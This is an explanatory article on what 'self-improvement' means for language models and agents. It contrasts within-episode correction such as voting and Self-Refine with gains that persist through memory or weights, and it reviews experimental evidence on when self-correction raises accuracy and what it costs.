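# Self-correction within an episode and lasting self-improvement in language model research

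## What a language model keeps when an episode ends

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means a system gets better through its own activity. The idea is decades old. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that I. J. Good speculated in 1966 about machines able to design more capable successors, and that in 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber described systems that generate and evaluate modified versions of themselves.

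In recent years researchers have also applied the word "self-improvement" to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn from enormous quantities of text to predict how a given text continues. Here the word often means only that a model drafts an answer, rereads it, finds a mistake and fixes it. The second draft is better, but the model hasn't changed, and it may well make the same mistake if it gets the same question the next day. Other methods do leave the system better at its next task. Papers use the same word for both, which causes trouble, and to understand why, readers need to know where these systems store information and what they discard.

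### Why a deployed model starts from nothing

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. When training ends, the developer fixes the weights and deploys the model. The model uses these weights to answer questions but does not change them. The only other thing that shapes an answer is the text supplied with the request.

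OpenAI's documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous because the model receives the earlier messages again with each new one. OpenAI can store those messages so that the programmer sends only a reference to them, but it still bills all the earlier text as input to the new request. It also promises not to train its models on data from this programming interface without the customer's explicit consent, so what a customer's program sends to the model does not normally affect the weights.

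A model's context is the text it receives, which Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines as the set of tokens included when the model generates its output. A token is a fragment of text about four characters long. Every model has a context window, which limits how many tokens a single request can hold. The limit for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, is 128,000 tokens, while a typical book is about 670,000 tokens according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook. The handbook also states that "every inference call begins from scratch."

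Much current work concerns agents, which are language models that run in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, until they finish a task. Within a task, an agent makes many requests in a row, and each includes what happened earlier. The system usually clears this context when the task ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do retain information, describes this as the normal way to build, deploy and test agents: the agent receives a task, reasons, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets. One such attempt or session is called an episode, and the point at which the system discards the context is the reset boundary. Suppose a programming agent spends an hour finding out that a project's tests fail unless the computer's clock is set to a certain time zone. Unless this is recorded outside the context, the agent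 will spend another hour finding it out in the next session. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic called this the core challenge of long-running agents: each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

Whether an agent is episodic doesn't depend on how long it runs. Ding and colleagues count an agent that runs continuously but wipes everything between requests as episodic, and one that wakes once a day and acts on stored records as "always-on". It does depend on where an episode ends, which authors have some freedom to decide. If an agent tries a puzzle five times with its earlier failures still in view, one researcher may count the tries as one episode and another as five. The failures carry over between episodes only under the second count. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore insist, in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn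 after deployment, that authors state the boundary across which they measure persistence.

### Where a change can sit

When an agent changes as a result of its own work, the change can be stored in any of three places.

The working context holds the instructions, the task, the results that tools have returned and the model's own reasoning so far. Changes to it take effect at once, so an error message alters the next thing the model writes. These changes are also the least durable, because the reset removes them. Some are lost sooner, since a long task can overflow the window and the oldest material may then drop out. Ding and colleagues also cite experiments in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long context.

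The scaffold, also called a harness, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: standing prompts, memory files, tools and the control code that decides what to run next. Most of it is ordinary text and programs on a disk, so it survives the reset. People can read it, edit it and restore an earlier copy, and so can the agent if it has permission. But a note in a memory file has no effect until the scaffold loads it into the context of a later episode, where the model can read it. This step fails surprisingly often. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six memory entries before seeing each task. The model received the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

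Weights also survive the reset, and a change to them affects every later episode without taking up room in the context. Changing them requires further training, which is slower and more expensive than editing a file, and the change is much harder to undo. Ding and colleagues point out that nobody can delete a single fact from a weight matrix the way a person can delete a line from a memory file, or easily trace a behaviour to the update that caused it. Test-time training methods, however, adjust weights during use, for one query or one session. If the system then restores the original weights, this change is lost at the reset too.

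When an episode ends, the context is lost, but the scaffold and (normally) the weights remain. A change that lasts is not necessarily an improvement. In research for Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a Claude agent playing the video game *Pokémon Red* wrote down the wrong location for a building and got lost as a result. According to a Chinese press account, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, the agent reached the next city after the system checked the note against the raw session record and corrected it. A run that kept the faulty note went back and forth and never arrived.

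### Three agents

In this example with invented figures, three agents each work through a hundred new tasks a week, equally hard from week to week. All three use the same model, which nobody retrains, and the system clears the context after every task. In the first week, each agent solves 60% of its tasks at the first attempt.

The first agent, the corrector, checks each answer, reads any error the check returns and tries again, which raises its success rate from 60% to 70%. It saves nothing, so its first attempts the following Monday still succeed 60% of the time.

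The second agent, the note-taker, submits its first answers without correcting them, but saves a short file of lessons while it works. Starting the next Monday, the scaffold loads this file at the start of every task, and the agent now solves 66% of tasks on the first attempt.

The third agent, the note-reviser, does the same in the first week and also starts the second week at 66%. During the second week it checks which of its notes were useful and rewrites its note-taking instructions so that it records rules it has tested instead of describing how each task went. It then takes that week's notes under the new instructions.

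| Agent (all figures invented) | Week 1, first attempts | Week 1, final answers | Week 2, first attempts | Week 3, first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Note-taker | 60% | 60% | 66% | 71% |
| Note-reviser | 60% | 60% | 66% | 75% |

The corrector performs within-episode correction, which improves the answer before the reset but doesn't benefit any later episode. The note-taker achieves a persistent gain, which is better performance in a later, independent episode because of something the system kept from an earlier one. The note-reviser achieves an inherited gain, because it also used what it kept from one round to make the next round's improvement. Only the note-reviser changed its improver, the part of a system that proposes, tests and accepts changes.

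The corrector delivers more correct answers than the other two for the first two weeks. It scores 70% every week, against 66% for the others in week two, and falls behind only in week three. But a high score is no evidence that a system is improving. Lorica likewise points out that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. The useful measure in the table is therefore first-attempt accuracy, the share of tasks solved from a fresh start before any correction.

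The note-reviser's extra four points in week three also count as evidence only because the two note-keeping agents started week two at the same level, with equally good notes. Han and colleagues include this condition in a scale of evidence from L0 to L3. The corrector is at L0, "task-local adaptation", and the note-taker is at L1, "persistent capability gain". L2 requires that the system revise part of its own improvement process and keep using the revision. L3 also requires that the revised process produce larger gains than the old one from the same starting point, with matched resources and independent tests. If the note-reviser had reached only 71% in week three, it would still have revised its improver, but the revision would have produced no extra gain.

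Some evidence suggests that the way a model takes notes matters a great deal. In the *Pokémon Red* tests, IT之家 reports, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files and won one of the game's badges, while Claude Fable 5 kept 10 files and won four. But Claude Fable 5 is more capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the notes.

### Which of them is self-improving?

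There are three views.

- On the any-gain view, a system improves itself whenever its own work makes its results better, so all three agents qualify.
- On the lasting-gain view, the system must also do better in a later, independent episode because of something it kept, which excludes the corrector.
- On the inherited-gain view, what the system kept must in turn help to produce its next improvement, which leaves only the note-reviser.

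*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the recent literature by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), shows that "self-improvement" is used for methods that have very little in common. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own output while its weights stay fixed. STaR trains a model on data that the model generated. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own code. A reset would erase Self-Refine's changes, which are in the context, but not STaR's changes to the weights or the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its scaffold. The many related terms (self-correct, self-reward, self-play, self-distill, self-evolve) do not help much, because they name techniques without indicating what remains afterwards.

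Chen and colleagues complain about this vocabulary, but their own definition is broad. They write that a system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version "of itself or of its own outputs", which includes a system that only corrects its outputs within an episode. Ren and colleagues exclude such a system by defining self-improvement as durable change to the weights or the scaffold. However, they don't use this definition consistently. Their historical chapter describes agents that revise their plans as they work, through temporary changes in the context, and calls this "short-horizon self-improvement".

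The dispute over the word "self-improvement" matters because readers associate it with Good's machines. A reader who sees it in a paper's title may reasonably expect a system that will be better next month than it is now, and perhaps one that also gets better at improving itself. Ordinary before-and-after measurements do little to correct this impression. The corrector's rise from 60% to 70% looks more impressive on a chart than the note-taker's rise from 60% to 66%, but a chart that stops at the end of week one doesn't show which gain will last into week two.

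Commercial products now offer both kinds of change. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "outcomes", in which a separate grader compares an agent's work with a written standard and sends it back if it falls short. The agent may revise up to three times by default and 20 at most, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Anthropic reported that outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. The same announcement introduced "dreaming", which runs between sessions. It reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and builds a new store for later use. Anthropic's wording fits the lasting-gain view, since it says agents "self-correct" with outcomes and invites customers to "build self-improving agents" with dreaming.

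Its evidence for lasting gains varies in quality. The announcement repeats a claim by Harvey, a company that uses these agents for legal work, that completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests, but doesn't explain what Harvey compared. The later memory research compared agents with and without memory. IT之家 reports that on a set of database questions from CL-Bench, a benchmark for continual learning, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644. The developer was testing its own models on one kind of task, but each model was compared with itself, so most of the difference probably does come from what the agent kept.

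## How within-episode correction works and when it raises accuracy

The corrector in the example above finished every week at 70% and started the next one at 60%. A system can make this kind of gain in two ways. The model can answer the same question several times and the system can pick one of the answers, or the model can read its own draft and revise it. Both use extra computation on the current task. Much of the research since 2022 is a debate over whether revising a draft achieves anything that answering again would not.

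### Voting on several answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a method with three steps. First, a prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Second, the model answers the same question many times. A system can make a model's output almost repeatable by always taking the likeliest next token (greedy decoding), but here it picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts follow different lines of reasoning. Third, the system ignores the reasoning and returns the final answer that came up most often. If a₁, a₂, …, aₘ are the final answers from m attempts, the system returns

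â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if attempt i gave the answer a, and 0 if it gave any other. The sum counts the votes for a, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 60% of the time. A majority vote of three attempts is correct if all three are right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is 64.8%. For a vote of five, the probability is 0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 68.3%. The gain comes entirely from taking the majority answer, since the model's earlier answers are not in its input and its accuracy on each attempt stays at 60%.

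The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake in one attempt doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. It also assumes that the model has the same 60% chance on every question. Real questions vary in difficulty, which affects the result substantially.

| Model's chance of being right on one attempt (two possible answers) | One attempt | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
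| 60% on every question | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% on every question | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 60.0% | 59.4% | 57.7% |

In the bottom row the model's average is still 60%, but voting now lowers it. Three votes raise accuracy on the easy questions from 90% to 97.2% but lower it on the hard ones from 30% to 21.6%. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), a paper on small models, cites earlier work which found that easy queries improved and hard ones degraded as the number of votes rose, so overall accuracy could rise and then fall.

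Having more than two possible answers helps, because the right answer then only needs to be the most common one. If a model adds up a bill correctly 40% of the time and makes a different mistake on each of the other attempts, the correct total easily wins the vote. Wang and colleagues proposed that their method works because correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on a final answer more than incorrect ones do. When they drew 40 answers per question, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for Google's PaLM model with 540 billion weights and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of GPT-3. For the much smaller UL2, it rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

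They also tried giving more weight to answers the model had assigned higher probability. On GSM8K, the best weighted vote scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions. A plain count could still find the right answer because the model had produced it often enough.

Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied it to agents that browse the web, sampling several candidates for each next action and carrying out the most common one. On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of browsing tasks, ten candidates raised success from 38.8% to 43.2%, and twenty did slightly worse than ten. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty, probably because votes split between different wordings of the same action. Very small votes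 can also lower accuracy. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote of three did so on two question sets, by 0.2 and 2.5 points, while using roughly three times the compute.

### Drafting, criticising and revising

Voting doesn't identify what is wrong with an answer. The best-known method that does is Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested on the OpenAI models of the day. It uses one model with three prompts, each containing a few worked examples. With the first prompt, the model writes a draft. With the second, it comments on the draft, and the examples steer it towards naming a specific passage and a specific remedy. With the third, it receives the task and all the drafts and comments so far, and writes a new draft. The last two steps repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal or the system reaches its limit of four rounds.

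In one example, the model is asked to write a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N, and its draft adds them one at a time. The feedback points out that this is slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next draft uses.

Madaan and colleagues compared the final refined draft with a single draft from the same model on seven tasks: replying in a dialogue, speeding up code, making code readable, reversing the sentiment of a review, inventing acronyms, writing text that includes up to 30 given concepts, and solving maths problems. Scores rose by about 20 points on average. For GPT-4, judges preferred the refined dialogue reply 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%, and the score for including the given concepts rose from 15 to 45. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

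Unlike the other tasks, maths barely improved. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. The weak point was the feedback, since ChatGPT commented that everything looked good on 94% of the maths answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than five percentage points.

This split has held up fairly well. On the tasks with large gains, the draft's flaws are easy to see, such as a missing word or a flat reply, whereas an arithmetic error can be in one line of an argument that otherwise reads smoothly. Chen and colleagues describe a later study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which refinement mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved adequacy, which is how faithfully the translation conveys the original, much less.

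The 2023 design also couldn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from the extra attempts, because it compared several rounds of work with one draft. As a partial check, the model revised without any feedback. On sentiment reversal the score fell from 43.2 to zero, which suggests the feedback was essential there, but on code optimisation it fell only from 27.5 to 24.8.

### When the model isn't told that it was wrong

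In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer in the first place. They noticed that some of the best results for self-correction relied on oracle labels, the known right answers, which the experiments used to decide when to stop. Their examples included Reflexion, in which a model writes down what went wrong and then tries again. With labels, the system retries only wrong answers, so the score can't fall.

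The experiment used the same procedure with and without the labels. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, then answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. With labels, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

The second of those gains is less impressive than it looks. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a wrong first answer leaves four. A program that guessed at random among those four, without repeating a guess and stopping at the right answer, would find it within two rounds half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%.

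Without labels, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and the gains disappeared.

| Accuracy without labels | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B), GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

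Huang and colleagues also tried other wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, but none improved on the first answer. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. They concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Asking a model to look for problems also makes it more likely to find some, and multiple-choice tests always offer another plausible option to switch to.

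The evidence that self-review lowers accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it fails to raise it. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its 6.5-point drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5, which answered the full set, lost only about a point there. But GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be noise, and no model in the study became more accurate by reviewing its own reasoning.

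Two further experiments compared correction with stronger baselines. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. With nine responses in total, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a plain vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate works as a kind of vote rather than as correction. They also returned to the Self-Refine task of writing text that includes a given list of concepts. They found that part of the original gain arose because the feedback prompt described the task more clearly than the first prompt had. With a better first prompt, a single draft scored 81.8. Applying the original self-correction procedure to that draft lowered the score to 75.1 and took seven model calls instead of one.

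### What newer models changed

Models have changed a great deal since Huang and colleagues' paper. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the test, without labels or any outside feedback, on models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. Pooled across the models, self-correction now helped on every benchmark, though much more on some than on others.

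The largest gains came on SAT (satisfiability) problems, in which the solver must find values for true-or-false variables that satisfy every condition on a list. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the list. Accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

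Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, so the extra attempt may explain some of this gain, but their counts of changed answers suggest that it can't explain all of it. Mistral Large solved about 35% of the SAT problems at first. If its second pass had been a fresh attempt that ignored the first, it would probably have got many of those wrong, since it fails most of the time. Instead, it changed right answers to wrong ones on only 2.1% of the problems and corrected wrong answers on 32.5%. The model must have been telling good answers from bad ones, which the 2023 models could not do on maths.

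On other tasks, self-correction still helped little or lowered performance. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and ended up with a lower score. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily a solver could check an answer in each BBEH sub-task, and the ratings correlated with the average gain from self-correction (0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Self-Refine found the same difference between tasks where errors are easy to see and tasks where they aren't.

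Meanwhile, developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. These reasoning models try an approach, find a problem and start again. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared reasoning models with general-purpose models of the same size. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model, reached its best accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation than the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The general-purpose models plateaued at what the paper calls a "reasoning floor", and more sampling or searching did not get them past it.

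A stronger first attempt leaves less for a separate round of correction to fix. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason Google's strongest models gain little from such a round, since they may already correct themselves while they reason. However, Chen and colleagues report work showing that models that do this can use thousands of tokens on trivial problems, and that their wrong solutions contain more unproductive self-reflection than right ones of the same length. Corrections made during reasoning last only for the episode, as a second draft does, but the skill of making them is lasting because it was trained into the weights.

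### Feedback from outside the model

When a model can't judge its own code, running the code helps because a failed test gives the model information it didn't have. Chen and colleagues find that almost every new refinement system in their survey relies on an outside signal of this kind, such as a test run, a retrieved document or a logical solver, and they conclude "no external signal, no reliable improvement". The SAT results above are an exception, although there the question contained everything the model needed to check its answer. The strongest outside signal comes from proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a mathematical proof. A system that revises until the checker accepts its proof runs almost no risk of accepting a wrong one.

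An outside signal can still be useful even if the model learns nothing from it. Suppose a model's program fails a test, the system shows the model the error message, and its second program passes. The error message may have helped, but models answer partly at random, so the second program might equally have passed if the system had discarded the first and asked again. Earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), found that self-repair on code benchmarks often did no better than independent samples using the same amount of compute.

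Two experiments from 2026 used placebos, as medical trials do, to find out which part of the feedback matters. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave 378 short Python tasks to three small Qwen code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Each model wrote one program per task. If the program failed, the model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions. The first, which Verma calls blind resampling, repeated the original request without mentioning the failure. The second, the placebo, showed the model its failed program with only a notice that it was incorrect. The third added the real test output, and the fourth also told the model to write a diagnosis before trying again.

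| Tasks solved | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and bare notice (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

With test feedback, the smallest model scores 12.2 points higher than in the first row but 6.1 points lower than with blind resampling, so comparing only with the first row would make self-repair look effective. For the largest model, the retry conditions are statistically tied. Real test output did not significantly outperform the placebo at any model size.

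Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. A model that sees its failed program tends to patch it, even when the whole approach is wrong. When the model could see its previous attempt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Adding two solved programs from other tasks made no measurable difference, so prompt length didn't explain the effect. The effect also appeared in two DeepSeek code models, so it wasn't specific to Qwen.

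İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested even smaller models (0.5 to 1.5 billion weights) on harder cases, 290 combinations of task and model in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each method then got four more attempts per case. Blind resampling solved 26 cases, and so did showing the model its failed code together with facts from the test run. Showing the failed code with generic filler instead of the facts solved 11, and showing the failed code alone solved 8. The facts did help in this study, unlike in Verma's, but only enough to offset the harm from showing the failed code. The advantage of real facts over filler reversed in a small separate sample, and İşcan doesn't treat the tie at 26 as proof that the two methods are equally good.

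The small models in Verma's experiment couldn't use the explanation of a failure, but the tests still helped under every condition, including the "blind" one. A task counted as solved as soon as any attempt passed, and the system then stopped retrying, so the tests selected the one good program from up to nine. They served the same purpose as Huang and colleagues' oracle labels, but unlike those labels, tests are often available to a programmer.

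These results are also weak evidence about the strongest current models, which weren't tested. Verma found that the penalty for showing a failed program shrank as the model's first attempts got better (a correlation of 0.96, though across only six configurations). This makes sense, because a good model's failed program is usually almost right and worth patching. By that reasoning, a frontier model debugging a large project ought to benefit from reading the error, since starting again would throw away an hour of mostly sound work. Verma's tasks were single short functions, where starting again wastes the least work.

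### What a point of accuracy costs

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, compare voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents on a common scale of estimated computing time, measured relative to a single chain-of-thought answer. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer the question, a second layer of copies reads all the answers and writes new ones, and so on until a single copy combines the last set. They ran 34 configurations, varying the number of samples, copies and rounds. The main test used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

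The single answer scored 64.3%. Voting peaked at 68.7% with ten samples, and debate reached 70.0% with four copies and two rounds. Mixture-of-agents did best, scoring 71.4% with five copies and four layers, or 16 separate answers in total. That was 7.1 points above the single answer and took about 20 times the computation. Self-refinement used more computation than the single answer but scored lower, which is consistent with the findings of Huang and colleagues.

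Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over voting is weak evidence on its own, though related configurations showed a similar pattern. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which tested debate on open-weight models, found that it beat voting only slightly on average because many wins and losses cancelled out. Wunderlich and colleagues also left out reasoning models, so their figures describe a type of model that developers no longer offer as their flagship.

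Even at face value, the best result took a lot of computation. On 1,000 questions, a gain of 7.1 points means 71 more correct answers, and the extra computation equals about 19,000 single answers, or roughly 270 for each additional correct one. Most of the gain was already available at about five times the baseline computation, and the paper recommends plain voting below three times the baseline. Difficult questions benefited most. At the highest levels of computation, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on questions the model had solved less than a quarter of the time, and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones. These figures are averages over all the methods, so they don't contradict the finding that voting alone can hurt accuracy on hard questions.

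Using a larger model can work better than giving a smaller one more computation. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights never reached 53%, even in configurations that used more computation than one answer from the larger model. Snell and colleagues had earlier shown that a smaller model given extra computation at the time of use can outperform a larger one. Wunderlich and colleagues think the outcome depends on how strong the small model is initially, and add that compressing both models' weights may have hurt the small one more.

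Methods of retrying code also differ in how many tokens they use. With Verma's smallest model, retries with a written diagnosis used 345,000 output tokens over the whole test, compared with 63,000 for blind resampling, and gave a worse result.

Researchers have found ways to reduce this computation. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* lists methods that stop sampling once the vote looks settled, predict how many samples a question needs, or share one budget across many questions, and it proposes a gate that decides whether to vote at all. But with all of these methods, the extra computation is needed again for every question that goes to a vote. PaLM needed 40 answers per question to reach 74.4% on GSM8K. If it took the same test again, it would still need 40 answers per question to reach that score, and a single attempt would still score 56.5%. The 39 spare solutions to each problem, some of them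 correct, are discarded with the rest of the context unless somebody saves them, for instance to train the model on the answers that won the vote. Similarly, if the corrector needs 20 times the computation to gain its extra ten points, it will still need that much no matter how long it has been in use.

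## The case for calling any self-made gain self-improvement

Although voting and revision leave the model no better than before, many researchers call them self-improvement, usually with "inference-time" or "test-time" in front. Both terms refer to running a trained model, as opposed to training it. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) uses "self-improvement inference" to mean a procedure in which a model rewrites its response, then rewrites the result, for any number of rounds. In *Recursive Introspection* (2024), Qu, Zhang and colleagues trained models to correct themselves and wrote that improving a response over successive attempts "is equivalent to a form of 'self-improvement', at test time". *QLASS* (2025), a paper on language agents, divides self-improvement into training on self-generated data and using more computation at inference.

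### How surveys define it

*A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) is the plainest example of the broad use of "self-improvement". It restricts the term to methods that leave the model's weights frozen, and sorts these into three groups. Independent methods, such as self-consistency voting, change how the model picks tokens or samples answers. Context-aware methods add material to the input, such as retrieved documents. Model-aided methods use other models. The survey also includes methods that make a model faster, but cites neither Self-Refine nor Reflexion. Under its definition, a model can improve itself without reviewing its own output.

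In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) treat refinement at inference as one stage of a larger cycle. The model collects or generates training data, selects the best of it, trains on it, and refines its outputs when in use, while an automatic evaluator monitors the whole process. Self-Refine and Reflexion belong to the refinement stage. They justify including this stage by comparing refinement with training. In both, an answer is proposed and judged, and the judgement leads to a change, though refinement changes the output and training changes the weights.

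They put speculative decoding in the same stage. In this method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so the answer arrives sooner but is normally no better. They include it because faster generation brings feedback sooner and makes training data cheaper to produce. That shows speculative decoding is useful to a self-improving system, not that it is self-improvement. Their definition is also stricter than their scheme suggests. They write that self-improvement "is not a one-off refinement" and that each round must build on earlier ones to produce stronger signals for later updates. A run of Self-Refine updates nothing, so under this definition it qualifies only as part of a larger process.

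Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, prefer the word "self-evolution" and distinguish two modes by timing. Intra-test-time self-evolution happens during a task to improve performance on that task, while inter-test-time self-evolution happens between tasks to improve performance on future ones. Their intra-test-time examples include Self-Refine, Reflexion and AdaPlanner. The AdaPlanner agent breaks a task into sub-goals and predicts what it will observe at each. When a prediction fails, it rewrites the plan and resumes from an intermediate point.

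But Gao and colleagues' criteria for self-evolution include that updates have "a persistent, policy-changing effect" (an agent's policy is its way of choosing actions), and AdaPlanner's revised plan doesn't obviously have one. Gao and colleagues seem aware of the tension, since they decline to apply a rigid threshold and call early forms such as feedback-driven prompting "proto-evolution". So of these three surveys, only Dong and colleagues' has a definition that the corrector, which fixes its answers and saves nothing, could meet by itself.

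The widest use of "self-improvement" comes from *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which defines its subject as a system's capability "to improve itself during deployment by exploiting test-time feedback". A system can do this by changing its stored state or by spending more computation on search, checking and tools, which typically leaves no lasting change. Niu, Chen and colleagues think the concept of learning is too narrow to cover what happens at inference, but they exclude any gain that becomes available only after a separate, offline training run. Taking a vote among several answers to one question therefore counts as test-time intelligence, while retraining overnight on the day's answers doesn't, even though only the retraining would leave the model better the next day.

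### The arguments

The simplest argument for the broad use is that the system produces the gain by its own work. When the corrector raises its score, nobody edits its answers or supplies a better model. This condition excludes some cases, such as the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised. There, a model retried until its answer matched an answer key, so part of its gain came from the key. Yang and colleagues allow more outside help, including critics, verifiers and even teacher models, provided the loop runs without people.

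However, knowing who made an improvement doesn't settle what was improved. In English, "self-" can mean that someone did a thing on their own, as in "self-published", or that they did it to themselves, as in "self-taught". But in ordinary speech about people, "self-improvement" means that the person ends up better. A student who corrects a spelling mistake in her essay has improved the essay. If she also learns the spelling, she has improved herself a little, but a model that only corrects itself within an episode has no way of doing that.

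A defender might answer that users want good answers and don't care about anything else. Someone with a single satisfiability problem should let Mistral Large check its work, which nearly doubled its accuracy in Stav and colleagues' tests, and it makes no difference to her whether the model remembers anything afterward. This is a good reason to use correction, and sometimes to choose it over a memory system, but it is a weaker reason to call correction self-improvement. The user never sees the draft, so to her the product is exactly as accurate next month as it is today. If she comes back every day, the correction has to be run again every day, which gives her a reason to care whether the gain lasts.

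The most interesting argument is that one theory can cover both correction and training. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) draws on the idea of sharpening: a model often has the knowledge to answer well but doesn't reliably use it, and self-improvement shifts its output towards answers that it would itself rate highly. If r_self is the score the model's own criteria give to an answer y, the aim for a question xᵢ is to find weights

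θᵢ ≈ arg max_θ r_self(y | xᵢ, θ), with y drawn from the model with weights θ.

Nothing new enters the model on this account. The method brings out what the paper calls "hidden latent knowledge".

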